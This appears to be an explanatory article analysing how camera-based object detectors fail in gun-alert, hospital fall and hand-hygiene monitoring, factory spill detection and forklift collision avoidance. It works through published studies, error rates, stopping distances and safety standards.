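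Requiring three detections before raising an alarm causes more misses when the detector recognises the real object poorly. Suppose a gun is visible for only five frames and the results for each frame are independent. If the detector finds the gun in 80% of frames, the alarm goes off 94% of the time. If it finds the gun in only 30% of frames, because the gun is small or badly lit, the alarm goes off 16% of the time, compared with 83% if one detection were enough. At 10 frames per second, waiting for the third detection delays the alarm by at least 0.2 seconds.

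### Adding a second model

A second model can check each alert before anyone receives it. Because it runs only on alerts, it can be larger and slower than the detector, and it can use the camera's original frame, which has more detail than the shrunken copy the detector uses.

If the second model passes 5% of false alarms and 95% of real detections, it cuts 86 false alarms a day to about four. It also lowers the chance of reporting a real gun from 90% to 86%, and it delays every real alert by an amount that depends on the model and the hardware.

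The number of false alarms falls this far only if the second model doesn't tend to repeat the detector's mistakes. A model trained on similar pictures may well mistake the same objects for guns. Vision-language models also report absent objects, a systematic error that *DASH* examines.

*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* suggests that future detectors could use a stronger model or neighbouring frames when a prediction is uncertain. Checking only uncertain predictions saves computation, but it would probably not have caught the false alert on the crisp packet, which reportedly had a confidence of 90%. For rare targets, the stronger model should check confident alerts too.

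### Human review

People can use information the detector lacks. They may know that the school band is rehearsing or that a student has just received a packet of crisps, and they can replay the video to see what the object does next. In Baltimore County, the school's reviewers quickly recognised the mistake.

But human review can't fully make up for a very high number of false alarms. If reviewers wrongly approved just 1% of the 86 false alarms a day in the earlier example, about 315 false alerts a year would still reach the police. Reviewers can also dismiss a real gun, especially if the picture is small or dark.

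Review also takes time. Undark reports a claim that ZeroEyes takes less than five seconds to go from capturing an image to alerting the police. Cancelling the Baltimore County alert took up to two minutes, far longer than the shooting at Antioch lasted.

A site that sends alerts to everyone at once avoids this delay, but then a cancellation has to reach everyone too. If the Kenwood alert had gone at first only to the three officials who reviewed it, the principal would have had nothing to forward to the police. But if the gun had been real, everyone else would have been warned up to two minutes later. A site that can't accept that delay can have the software replace the original picture with a cancellation notice on every recipient's screen, so that anyone who opens the alert learns it is no longer valid.

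## What do these failures mean in hospitals?

A hospital ward at night combines most of the conditions described so far. The lights are low, the patient lies under a blanket, staff lean over the bed in front of the camera, and the camera may be on a cart that someone recently moved. Hospitals use detectors in these rooms mainly to warn staff that a patient is getting up or has fallen. Researchers have also used them to measure how staff work and whether they clean their hands. Some hospitals also run gun detection, which has the same problem there as in schools because guns are rare.

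A blanket pulled up to a patient's chin leaves only the head in plain view, and the head is a small target even at 3 m. At that distance, a metre spans about 107 pixels in the earlier example camera's shrunken frame, so a head 15 cm wide and 23 cm long covers about 16 by 25 pixels. That is small by COCO's definition. The shape of the bedding can also help reveal a person, but few everyday photographs show people covered like this. Near-infrared mode removes the colour too. These conditions can do more harm together than their separate effects suggest, as Zhao and colleagues found when they combined unfamiliar poses with unfamiliar backgrounds.

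### Before and after training on ward images

The American company LookDeep Health sells video monitoring for patients at high risk of falling. *Continuous Patient Monitoring with AI* (Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's system performed in 11 hospitals. The camera unit processes one frame per second, reducing it to 1088 by 612 pixels and then to 608 by 608 for the detector, a YOLOv4 model. If the second step squeezes the whole frame into a square, as the description suggests, it keeps almost all of the height but only 56% of the width, so a patient lying across the view is shortened by nearly half in the image.

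The researchers tested an off-the-shelf YOLOv4 and five fine-tuned versions on 10,000 frames kept out of training. They report precision (P) and F1 score (F) for detecting people, so recall can be calculated as F × P / (2P − F).

| Ward images used for fine-tuning | Precision | F1 score | Recall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 700 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 2,474 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
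| 10,133 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 28,914 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 34,239 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The off-the-shelf detector was almost always right when it reported a person, but it missed about three people in four. Most of the improvement from fine-tuning came with the first 700 images, which a hospital could realistically collect and label itself. The latest version still missed about one person in seven.

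All the researchers are current or former LookDeep employees, and the 11 hospitals belong to a single network. YOLOv4 dates from 2020, so a newer detector might score better before training on ward images. But the comparison used the same frames throughout, so it is good evidence that a detector can do very badly on a ward without that training.

### Cameras on carts

LookDeep's cameras stand on mobile carts, so their distance, height and angle vary from room to room. Gabriel and colleagues estimated each camera's position from where the bed appeared in the picture, and concluded that the detector copes well with the variation. They based this on good overall results, which could hide poor performance from some positions, and didn't give separate scores for different positions. If a detector finds 90% of people from nine positions in ten and only 50% from the tenth, its overall recall is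 still 86%.

Moving a cart also misplaces any zone staff have drawn in the picture. In LookDeep's system, the person monitoring the patient by video marks a safety zone, and the software enlarges it slightly. If a bump turns the cart by 10 degrees, the zone shifts by about half a metre at a distance of 3 m. An alarm for crossing its edge may then go off while the patient is still in bed, or fail to go off when the patient gets up. Staff need to check the zone whenever the cart moves.

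### When a missed nurse makes a patient "alone"

LookDeep's software also reports a patient as alone when it detects only one person and identifies that person as a patient. It therefore wrongly reports a patient as alone if the detector misses a nurse at the bedside, and it fails to report that a patient is alone if the detector misses the patient.

Gabriel and colleagues compared these reports with logs that people made from video of ten patients over 54 patient-days. They used an earlier detector with an F1 score of 0.85 for people. Accuracy averaged 0.84 by day and 0.80 by night. It varied more between patients than between day and night, and for one patient the software overestimated how long the patient was alone at night.

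Accuracy of 0.80 may also be less impressive than it seems. If a patient is alone for 80% of the night, software that always reports "alone" scores 0.80. Recall and precision for the moments when somebody else is in the room would be more informative.

### What blurring protects and what it hides

Hospitals blur video to protect patients' privacy. How this affects detection depends on which pictures they blur.

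LookDeep blurs faces in the images it uses for training and testing, but on the ward its detector processes unblurred video. On a smaller set of 1,226 images, the latest version had an F1 score of 0.91 with blurred faces and 0.89 without blurring. Two earlier versions scored 0.04 lower without blurring. Gabriel and colleagues treat these small gaps as evidence that blurring does little harm. But because the detector does slightly worse on unblurred images, which it processes on the ward, the published scores may be a little too high.

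Other systems blur the picture on the staff's screen. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean ward where nurses watch blurred video, which the system blurs further when staff close the curtains for a procedure. Blurring gives nurses less detail for checking an alarm. If a system blurs the whole frame before detection, rather than only the displayed copy, it also affects the detector.

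Some places are too private for cameras. The Korean system doesn't cover bathrooms, where patients also fall. A monitoring system in an Italian hospital uses a timer there instead. The timer starts when a patient enters the toilet, and staff get an alert if the patient stays longer than the nurse has allowed. But if a patient falls straight away, the alert comes only when the time runs out.

### Operating theatres with the lights off

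During keyhole and robot-assisted operations, surgeons work from a camera image and the theatre lights are often off. Butler, Schouten and colleagues filmed 35 gynaecological operations in two Dutch theatres to measure how much time staff spend at the table (*Towards automatic quantification of operating table interaction in operating rooms*, 2025). They used a YOLOv3 detector to find people and a second network to locate their joints, without training either on images from the theatres.

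In one robot-assisted operation with the lights on, the software missed only a person behind a drip stand. Later in the same operation, with the lights off, it found one of 12 people. In a keyhole operation with the lights off, it found two of five. The three it missed were largely hidden or facing away, so darkness was not the only possible cause. Butler and colleagues chose these frames to illustrate successes and failures, so they can't be used to estimate a general miss rate.

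In one keyhole operation, clothing also caused problems. The staff at the table were hard to make out because they wore the same colour as the patient's blanket, while the software detected two spectators throughout. This probably helps to explain why the software measured an unusually low share of time spent at the table. Similar clothing makes it hard to follow people from frame to frame by appearance, so the researchers used a tracker that relies only on position and shape.

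The cameras also recorded fewer frames per second in the dark. The rate stayed close to 25 in open surgery, where the lights were on, but fell as low as 6.2 in robot-assisted surgery. The software counted a person as standing still if their head moved less than 17.5 pixels over five frames, which take 0.2 seconds at 25 frames per second and 0.8 seconds at 6.2. A head moving at 50 pixels per second covers 10 pixels in the first case and 40 in the second, so the software would count the same movement as standing still in the light and as moving in the dark. Rules based on seconds instead of frames avoid this problem.

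Misses can distort statistics even when nobody needs an alarm. The software generally detected people at the table more reliably than people elsewhere in the room. Suppose four of ten people are at the table, and the detector finds all of them but only half of the other six. It then reports that 57% of the people (four of seven) are at the table, when the true figure is 40%. In keyhole surgery, the software recorded 70.3% of time as spent at the table, while people who labelled the videos recorded 38.3% as spent interacting with the patient. Misses explain only part of this gap, because someone can stand at the table without touching the patient.

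### Detecting a fall

A fall detector has to distinguish someone who has fallen from someone who is sitting, bending or lying in bed. *Lightweight Attention-Augmented YOLOv5s for Accurate and Real-Time Fall Detection in Elderly Care* (Yang, Nguyen and Chansanam, 2025) reports a recall of 92.5% and a precision of 93.8% for a small YOLO model trained to do this.

They also say it still fails below 100 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), above 1,000 lux, or when the light changes by more than 500 lux per minute. A ward at night is usually well below 100 lux, a bed in direct sun can exceed 1,000, and switching on a ceiling lamp can easily change the light too quickly. The researchers don't report recall at each light level, so these limits are only a rough guide.

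The test images were also easier than footage from a real ward. Volunteers acted out the falls, and some images came from the internet or image generators. Yang and colleagues also removed frames with very poor exposure, blurred bodies or people more than 70% hidden, so the 92.5% recall doesn't apply to the conditions in which a night-time fall alarm most needs to work.

To cut false alarms, the software keeps a "fall" box only if it meets three conditions: the score is above 0.7, the box is wider than it is tall, and its centre is in the lowest 40% of the picture. The last two conditions depend on how the camera is installed. In the earlier example, a person lying with their feet towards the camera produced a box 23 pixels high and 16 wide, which the software would discard. If the example camera hangs 3 m up and tilts down by 30 degrees, anyone lying more than about 4 m away is too high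 in the picture to meet the third condition. An installer therefore has to test falls in several directions and at the far end of the room, or change the rules to suit the camera.

Two of the misses that Yang and colleagues show happened because the scores were below the software's limit. A person partly behind a curtain scored 0.51, and one filmed from close to the floor scored 0.63. A limit of 0.5 might have caught both, but it could also have added false alarms. The software already mistook people for falling when they sat down quickly on a bed, squatted to tie their shoelaces or bent to pick something up.

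### Do camera alarms prevent falls?

Detecting a fall doesn't prevent it, so a hospital also needs to know whether patients fall less often with the cameras than without them. Lee and colleagues studied this on a Korean cancer ward. *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients* (Gervasi, Perego and colleagues, 2025) studies the Italian system with the toilet timer. *AI-based patient monitoring for fall prevention in stroke patients* (Danial, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in a Malaysian stroke unit.

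| Study | Main triggers for an alert | Falls with cameras | Falls without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Lying or sitting on the floor, squatting, bending | 17 (1.02 per 1,000 patient-days) | 20 (1.29 per 1,000 patient-days) |
| Gervasi and colleagues | Legs leaving the bed, walking away, leaving the room, long toilet visits, falls | 5 (2.8 per 1,000 patient-days) | 15 (6.7 per 1,000 patient-days) |
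| Danial and colleagues | Sitting up, leaving the bed, falls, depending on the patient's risk | 1 among 30 patients | 6 on the whole ward in the previous year |

The Korean study is the largest, comparing 3,002 admissions before the cameras were installed with 3,002 similar admissions afterwards. It found no significant effect on falls. After adjustment for weight and fall risk, the odds of a fall were 1.48 times as high with the cameras, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.65 to 3.60, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or serious harm. The study counted falls from incident reports, and cameras may reveal falls that would otherwise go unreported, which would hide a benefit.

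The Korean system had detected 99.7% of falls in an earlier performance test. The results didn't include a false alarm rate, which matters because software that labels every picture as a fall would detect 100% of falls. The ward study also didn't measure false alarms, or how quickly nurses responded. The system's triggers may limit it too, because an alert about a patient who is already on the floor can bring help sooner but can't prevent the fall.

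The Italian system warns earlier, and its results look much better. Gervasi and colleagues report a 79% lower risk of falling after adjustment, even though staff tended to give the monitored beds to patients at higher risk. But the adjusted model estimates ten effects from at most 20 falls. Without adjustment, the reduction was 57%, with a confidence interval from an 88% reduction to a 24% increase. Patients were not assigned to beds at random, so other differences between the groups could have affected the result.

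In the Italian monitored beds, all five patients who fell had set off an alert beforehand, but the nurses couldn't reach them in time. Better detection would not have prevented these falls unless it had also given an earlier warning.

Danial and colleagues claim an 83% reduction in falls by comparing one fall among 30 monitored patients with six among everyone on the ward in the previous year. The unit admitted 737 patients in 2024. If it admitted about as many the year before, 0.8% of its patients fell then, compared with 3.3% of the monitored patients. This makes the claimed reduction meaningless, though it doesn't show that the system caused falls, because most of the 30 were at high risk. The researchers include an employee of the company that makes the system, as do the Korean study's researchers.

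A Swedish study plan, *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals*, calls for 1,839 patients at each measurement point. Assuming five falls per 1,000 patient-days and an average stay of five days, that many patients would have about 46 falls. The Korean study had 37 falls across both groups, and the Italian one had 20. A study on a ward where falls are rarer would need even more patients to detect the same proportional improvement.

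### Alarm fatigue

A detector that raises too many false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or stop responding, even to real alarms.

Older bed and chair alarms, which use pressure pads instead of cameras, suggest how much staff time false alarms could take. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study in which 52% of alarms were false. When no nurse was already in the room, the average response time was 65 seconds. If a ward monitored 20 beds and each produced ten alarms a day, 104 of the 200 alarms would be false at that rate. Staff would spend about 1.7 hours a day on false alarms if each took a minute.

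Pu and colleagues randomly assigned 18 Australian hospital wards either to reduce their use of such alarms or to aim for none, with wards switching at different times. Reducing the alarms did not increase falls by more than the limit the researchers had set, two per 1,000 bed-days, although the result only just met it. The effect of eliminating the alarms on falls was uncertain, but patients reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less. The trial shows that a hospital can't assume an alarm prevents falls just because it detects patients getting up, though it doesn't show whether camera alarms work better.

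The Malaysian pilot of a camera system probably understates the false alarm rate. The system raised 1,439 alerts for 30 patients, or about 48 each. Danial and colleagues divide the 67 confirmed false alarms by all 1,439 alerts to get 4.7%, but staff attended only 732 alerts. Dividing by those gives 9.2%. They also report no missed attempts to leave the bed, but they don't describe a separate record that could have revealed any.

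An alert can also be correct but unnecessary, for example when a patient who can walk safely gets up. The Malaysian system tries to reduce such alerts without changing the detector, by adjusting its triggers to each patient's assessed risk. It alerts staff when a high-risk patient sits up, but for a low-risk patient it mainly waits for a fall or a long time out of bed at night. If staff have underestimated a patient's risk, they get less warning.

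The same system cancels an alert when it recognises a staff uniform at the bedside, so nurses don't have to press a button. But it could also cancel a real alert if a visitor is wearing similar clothing. A hospital can test for this by having people wearing ordinary clothes in the uniform's colour approach the bed during a trial alert.

### Watching whether staff clean their hands

Hospitals usually check hand hygiene by sending an observer, but staff often behave differently when they know someone is watching. Cameras could record far more cases. *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of automatic monitoring, 24 of which used cameras.

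In one intensive-care study, models trained on particular staff were 95% accurate, while the accuracy of models meant to work for anyone could fall to 56% because hand size and washing habits vary. A hospital can't easily train a model on every employee, particularly when it relies on temporary staff. In another study, security cameras mounted to the side failed to detect hands because of the angle, soap foam and motion blur. Using several cameras improved recognition by 12% to 18%, probably because one camera could record hands that were hidden from another.

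Most of the 45 studies took place in laboratories or were small pilots. Lin and colleagues class only one as a broader real-world use. In that study, staff at a burns centre cleaned their hands on 80.5% of occasions, up from 58.5%. The system combined cameras with wearable badges and weekly feedback to each staff member, so the improvement can't be credited to the cameras alone.

Errors in hand-hygiene monitoring can make one ward look worse than another. Suppose staff on two wards clean their hands on 60% of the occasions when they should. On both wards, the software wrongly counts 10% of the other occasions as cleaning. On the first ward, it detects 95% of real cleaning and reports a rate of 61%. On the second, a badly placed camera reduces detection to 80%, so the software reports 52%. Managers might criticise the second ward for a nine-point difference that comes entirely from the camera.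 A short period of human observation on each ward would reveal the error.

### What each kind of error costs

A suitable threshold depends on what happens after an error, and this differs between uses even on the same ward.

| Use | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that a patient is getting up | A patient who needs help may stand up alone and fall | A needless walk, disturbed sleep and slower responses to later alarms |
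| Alarm after a fall | The patient may lie on the floor until someone enters | A needless check on the screen or at the bedside |
| Record of time alone | A missed nurse makes care look scarcer than it is | A coat counted as a visitor makes the patient look attended |
| Hand-hygiene monitoring | Staff who cleaned their hands appear not to have done so | Poor hygiene goes uncorrected and may spread infection |
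| Measuring work in theatres | People missing from the count distort the results | Extra people distort the results |

Missing a bed exit or a fall can lead to injury, which favours a low threshold for both alarms. The threshold is harder to set for bed-exit warnings because of alarm fatigue. A fall alarm may be able to tolerate more false alarms per real fall if nurses can dismiss them by looking at a clear picture, but not if the picture is heavily blurred. For statistics, stable error rates matter more than low ones, because a hospital that knows its error rates can correct for them.

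### Adding to staff observation or replacing it

The harm from a miss also depends on whether a person is watching the patient. Suppose a sitter, a member of staff who stays at the bedside, catches 95 of 100 dangerous attempts to get up, and a detector catches 80. If their misses are unrelated, using both reduces the number of missed attempts from five to one. Replacing the sitter with the detector raises it from five to 20.

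Many hospitals use remote sitters, who each watch 12 to 15 patients by video and can speak to them through a loudspeaker or call a nurse. Lee and colleagues suggest that these sitters may prevent falls because they notice early signs of risky behaviour that current software can miss. In one programme Lee and colleagues cite, AI gave remote sitters visual cues about patients' movements. Falls dropped by 59%, and the hospital needed fewer sitter hours. This result is more promising than the Korean ones, but the two programmes differed in too many ways to conclude that the sitters were the reason.

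A remote sitter and the detector depend on the same camera, so the sitter isn't a fully independent check on the detector. If the room is too dark or a curtain blocks the view, both may miss the patient. A nurse who walks into the room doesn't rely on the camera, so regular rounds remain valuable even when a hospital uses both.

A detector meant to supplement nurses' checks can gradually replace them if nurses start to visit rooms less often because no alarm has gone off. None of the three fall studies measured whether this happened. A hospital can check by comparing how often staff enter monitored rooms before and after installation, especially at night, when the detector is likely to perform worst and fewer staff are on duty.

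## What do these failures mean on factory, warehouse and shop floors?

Detectors on factory, warehouse and shop floors mostly look for either hazards on the ground, such as spills, dropped goods and loose cables, or people near forklifts, mobile robots and machines. A spill alarm that comes a minute late is still useful, so the software can examine many frames and a person can check the result. When a forklift is about to hit someone, the software may have half a second to respond.

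### Why clear liquid on a shiny floor is so hard to detect

Most objects have a typical outline that a detector can learn, but a puddle's outline depends on the slope of the floor, the amount of liquid and how long it has been spreading. The labels are also ambiguous, because a trail of drops could reasonably get one box or twenty. If the label is one large box and the detector draws twenty small ones, the results are scored as twenty false alarms and a miss, even though the small boxes would have led staff to the spill.

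A puddle on a polished floor changes a camera's picture very little. Clear water has almost no colour, so it shows up mainly through reflections, and the polished floor reflects about as much light. For a camera 3 m up and 10 m away, still water reflects about 18% of the light that reaches it at that angle, and dry glazed tile about 22%. Water on rough concrete is easier to find because it makes the surface darker and shinier.

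A dry polished floor can also cause false alarms, because it reflects lamps and windows as bright patches that look like puddles. The low viewing angle makes real puddles harder to detect, since a 30 cm puddle at that distance is only about 3 pixels high in the earlier example camera's shrunken frame.

Thermal cameras can avoid visible reflections if the spill is warmer or colder than the floor, as hot coffee and chilled milk are. But liquid from a bottle that falls off a shelf starts at room temperature, much like the floor, and may stand out only slightly as it evaporates and cools. Thin films also reach the floor's temperature quickly.

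### Near-perfect test scores and a poor live result

Yeghiyan, Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting spills using thermal imaging*, compared colour and thermal cameras. They mounted both on a robot and took 4,000 images of floors with and without spills, half with each camera. The spills were water, cola and two juices, typically 5 to 30 cm across. One room had porcelain tiles and steady lighting, and the other had polished concrete and changing daylight.

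The researchers trained the VGG19 network separately on colour images, on thermal images, and on pairs of the two placed side by side in one picture. They tested each version on images kept out of training and in live trials with the robot.

| Input | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy in live trials |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 100% | 100% |
| Colour | 98.84% | 100% |
| Both, side by side | 100% | 60% |

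If half the live trials had a spill, always answering "spill" would score 50%, so 60% is very poor. The test images did not reveal the problem.

One reason may be that the training and test images came from the same two rooms. A robot moving past a puddle takes many similar pictures, and a random split scatters them across the training and test sets. If the robot took five pictures of each spill and 70% of all pictures went into training, a test picture would have a 99% chance of showing the same spill as at least one training picture. The network could then score well by recognising a particular puddle or patch of floor. Yeghiyan and colleagues don't say whether they kept pictures of the same spill together.

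They also don't explain the drop in the live trials. The live software may have aligned or scaled the paired pictures slightly differently from the prepared ones, which a test on prepared images can't reveal. We also can't rule out chance, because the paper doesn't give the number of live trials. If there were ten trials per input, six correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 26% to 88%, and ten correct answers with anything above 69%.

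The live trials took place in the same rooms as the training, so even the 100% results don't show how well the method would work elsewhere. Training in one room and testing in the other would have been a harder test.

The network also classifies whole images, so it detects a spill without showing where it is in the picture. That may be enough for a robot looking at a small area of floor but less useful for a ceiling camera that covers a whole aisle. And the images contained no foot traffic or nearby heat sources. Yeghiyan and colleagues suggest that the thermal network may simply detect departures from a uniform floor temperature. If so, a patch of sunlight or a recently parked forklift could cause a false alarm.

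Even without these complications, the test was too small to rule out frequent false alarms. It used about 100 thermal pictures of dry floor, and getting no errors on that many is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3%. A robot that takes a picture every ten seconds for 12 hours a day takes 4,320 pictures, so a 3% rate would mean about 130 false alarms a day.

An earlier supermarket study, *Hazard Detection in Supermarkets using Deep Learning on the Edge* (Murshed, Verenich and colleagues, 2020), had a similar weakness. The researchers trained a small network to sort pictures of supermarket floors into hazardous and clean. It was 92.7% accurate on a desktop computer and 92.0% on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that could fit on a robot. The researchers had only 1,180 real photographs. They made 300 more images by pasting groceries and spills onto clean floors, and another 5,020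 by flipping, shifting, zooming or brightening pictures. The 1,000 test images apparently came from the same pool, so some may have been altered copies of training images.

Developers can avoid this problem by setting aside all the photographs from some shops for testing before making any altered copies.

### Boxes, cables and the definition of a hazard

A dropped box is much easier to detect than water, but the detector also needs a rule for when a box is a hazard. The warehouse labelling rules in *General Hazard Detection* (2026), a benchmark of workplace hazards, count a single box on the floor as a violation. A detector that followed this rule perfectly would raise an alarm whenever an employee put a box down to unpack it. Staff would call that a false alarm, although it would be correct under the benchmark's rules. A site can reduce such alarms by marking the walkways and reporting only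 objects that stay in them for a few minutes.

Cables are too thin to show up well in most wide views. In the example camera's shrunken frame, a cable 1 cm thick is a third of a pixel wide at 10 m and reaches a full pixel only at about 3 m. Bounding boxes also fit cables badly. Seen from directly above, a 3 m cable lying diagonally across the floor fills less than 1% of its box.

Comparing the camera's view with a reference picture, as in the earlier check for a blocked camera, can also find items missing from the training set. But wet footprints can cause false alarms, and clear water on a shiny floor may change the picture too little to be detected. A few minutes' delay is usually acceptable, so staff can check the picture before anyone walks over. The shop still needs regular floor inspections to find spills the software misses.

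### How far ahead a truck has to detect someone

Germany recorded 18,491 reportable accidents with industrial trucks, including hand-operated ones, in 2023, according to Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV's *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2026), a German guide to collision-avoidance systems. Seven people died, and 294 accidents led to permanent incapacity for work. In 46.6% of the accidents, the victim was trapped, struck or run over.

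To prevent such an accident, a system has to detect the person early enough for the truck to stop. A truck moving at speed v travels v × t during the time t its software takes to confirm a detection, then v²/(2a) while braking with deceleration a. At 2 m/s, with 0.5 seconds to confirm and braking at 1 m/s², the truck needs 1 m plus 2 m, or 3 m, to stop.

A person may be walking towards the truck while it stops. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) plan for a walking speed of 1.6 m/s in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. The person covers another 4 m in the 2.5 seconds the truck takes to stop, so the system needs to detect them from 7 m away.

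| Truck speed | Truck's stopping distance | Time to stop | Distance the person walks | Detection distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 m | 1.5 s | 2.4 m | 3.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 3 m | 2.5 s | 4.0 m | 7.0 m |
| 3 m/s | 6 m | 3.5 s | 5.6 m | 11.6 m |

At 2 m/s, each extra tenth of a second before braking adds 36 cm to the required distance. If the system only warns a driver, who then needs another second to brake, that distance rises from 7 m to 10.6 m.

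Commercial forklift cameras may have a shorter range. Hyster's pedestrian camera detects people up to 5 m away across a 110-degree view (Transport Journal, 2025). Yale's camera also works within 5 m (Transport Journal, 2026). Based on the braking figures above, a truck that detects a person 5 m away can stop in time only if it travels no faster than about 1.5 m/s when the person is walking towards it, or 2.7 m/s when the person is standing still.

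A truck travelling at 2 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs only 4.4 m to stop, so a 5 m detection range isn't necessarily too short. But hard braking can make a load slide or tip, so a site should measure its trucks' stopping distance with a full load on its most slippery floor.

At these distances, corners, carried loads and unusual poses cause more trouble than a person's size in the image. A standing adult 7 m from the example camera is still about 78 pixels tall after the image is shrunk.

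### People who step out from behind racking

At a racking corner, the required detection distance may be longer than the line of sight. Suppose a truck drives along the racking with its camera s metres from the face of the racks, and a person in a side aisle walks towards its path, p metres from the end of the nearest rack. If both would reach the crossing point at the same moment, the camera first has a clear line to the person when the truck is

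p + s × v / w

from that point, where w is the person's walking speed. With s = 1.5 m, p = 0.5 m, a truck speed of 2 m/s and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the distance is 2.4 m. The truck needs 3 m to stop, so even a detector that never misses can't prevent it from reaching the crossing point.

Slowing to 1.5 m/s is barely enough, because the truck then needs slightly less than 1.9 m to stop and has slightly more. Mounting the camera well behind the front of the truck would remove that margin. A site can gain more room by keeping walkways away from the rack ends or making trucks stop at the corner. A fixed camera that looks down the side aisle can also warn the truck earlier.

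Radio tags can detect people without a line of sight. Workers wear a small transmitter, and a receiver on the truck responds when one comes near. Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV gives a range of up to 25 m, depending on the surroundings, and recommends tags only for closed sites with controlled entry, where everyone wears one. Shop customers have no tags, and a lorry driver visiting a warehouse could easily forget to wear one.

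### Crouching workers and carried boxes

Manufacturers' descriptions can make detecting people near forklifts seem like a solved problem. The German guide describes one AI camera as detecting people in any posture, even when they are crouching or partly visible, but gives no test results.

Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, installed three ceiling cameras around a robot arm in a laboratory that imitates a production hall. The software has to stop the arm when a person comes close, but not when a transport vehicle does. It missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people labelled across 2,520 frames, or 25%.

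The tests deliberately included difficult cases, so the miss rate would probably be lower on an ordinary shift. But the causes of the misses also occur in real workplaces. The detector had trouble with a person bending to tie a shoe and another mostly hidden by the box they were carrying. Protective suits that change a person's appearance can also cause misses.

Kurzidem and colleagues then considered whether combining frames could meet their safety target of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If each frame had an independent 25.18% chance of a miss, the chance of missing someone in nine frames in a row would be 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million, which they conclude would meet the target.

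The first difficulty is that the limit is per hour, while the chance of a miss is per group of nine frames. If people enter the area ten times an hour, the chance of missing at least one of them for the first nine frames is about 4 in 100,000 per hour, four times the limit. The chance rises with more entries.

The larger difficulty is that errors must be independent between frames, a condition Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge. A miss can persist from one frame to the next, as can a false alarm caused by a look-alike. If the detector can't recognise someone tying a shoelace, nine frames of the same pose hardly help. Accepting a detection from any one of the nine frames also adds false alarms. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in nine frames is 8.6%.

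The researchers therefore added other safeguards. Three cameras make it less likely that a box hides a worker from all of them, and ordinary motion-detection software responds to movement even when the detector doesn't recognise a person. Motion detection suits a fixed camera, although it may miss someone who stands still. It is much harder to use on a forklift, because the whole picture moves when the truck does.

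### Lasers, cameras and combinations of the two

A lidar measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, so its software can stop a vehicle for an obstacle without recognising what it is. The autonomous forklift in *ADAPT* (2025) groups nearby lidar points into objects and checks whether any is on a collision course, so it treats a crouching worker like any other obstacle. The developers also used a stereo camera successfully, but considered the lidar safer because it covers a wider area. After an emergency stop, the forklift waits for an operator before continuing.

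Cameras sometimes find people better than lidar does. In tests for an orchard vehicle described in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a camera with Mask R-CNN performed much better than software that looked for pedestrians in lidar data. The lidar recorded only a few points per person even at 10 m. Another method used the lidar to find the reflective strips on safety vests, but it worked well only within 4 m and couldn't detect a person whose strips were hidden.

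Reflective vests can also cause false alarms. In *LiDAR and Camera Detection Fusion*, Wei, Cagle and colleagues (2018) built a system to keep industrial vehicles out of areas marked by traffic cones with reflective poles. The lidar sometimes mistook other reflective surfaces, including vests, for the markers. The table gives the results at 3 to 20 m.

| Sensor | Markers detected | Other objects mistaken for markers |
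|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 93.90% | 27.00% |
| Camera | 97.60% | 0.00% |
| Both | 97.60% | 6.69% |

The combined system found no more markers than the camera alone. It made more false detections because it could also accept objects that only the lidar had detected. The targets were identical markers, so the percentages don't apply to people, but the result shows that a second sensor can add false detections without helping the system find more objects.

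### What machine-safety standards require

The sensors above differ in accuracy, but a machine builder also has to show what happens when one fails. Three international standards are particularly relevant:

- IEC 61496 covers sensors that detect people without contact, such as light curtains and laser scanners. It sets tests for what the sensor must detect and requires it to respond safely to its own faults.
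- ISO 13849 covers the parts of a control system that perform a safety function. It grades them from performance level (PL) a to e, partly by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. PL b requires less than 1 in 100,000, and PL d less than 1 in a million.
- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and normally requires PL d for detecting people in their path. Its test objects are cylinders that represent a standing person's leg and a person lying down.

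Laser scanners suit these rules well because they supply their own light, measure distance directly and can check their own electronics. The cylinder test makes sense for a scanner because a scanner has to detect any solid object. A camera that correctly recognises people might ignore a bare cylinder, and detecting the cylinder wouldn't show that the camera can find a crouching worker.

Misses by a neural network also fit poorly into a calculation based largely on faulty parts, because every component may be working as designed when the network misses people in protective suits. Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that current machinery standards offer no explicit method for using machine learning in a safety function. A more specific document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when they wrote in April 2026.

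Scanners can also fail to detect hazards. A typical one scans a flat plane near the floor, so it can miss a load that sticks out above that plane. Tihay, Lamy and colleagues, in *Prévention des collisions engins — piétons*, warn that a laser scanner may not detect a person dressed in black. They want suppliers of collision-warning devices to state such cases, the limits of use and the tests buyers should carry out.

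### Has anyone certified a camera that uses machine learning?

Some cameras do have a safety certificate. SICK, a German sensor maker, sells one with PL c certification that measures the distance to each point in its view (Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*). It can detect obstacles above the flat plane that a scanner covers. Because the camera measures distance, its certificate isn't evidence that a neural network can reliably recognise people. PL c is also one level below what ISO 3691-4 normally requires for detecting people.

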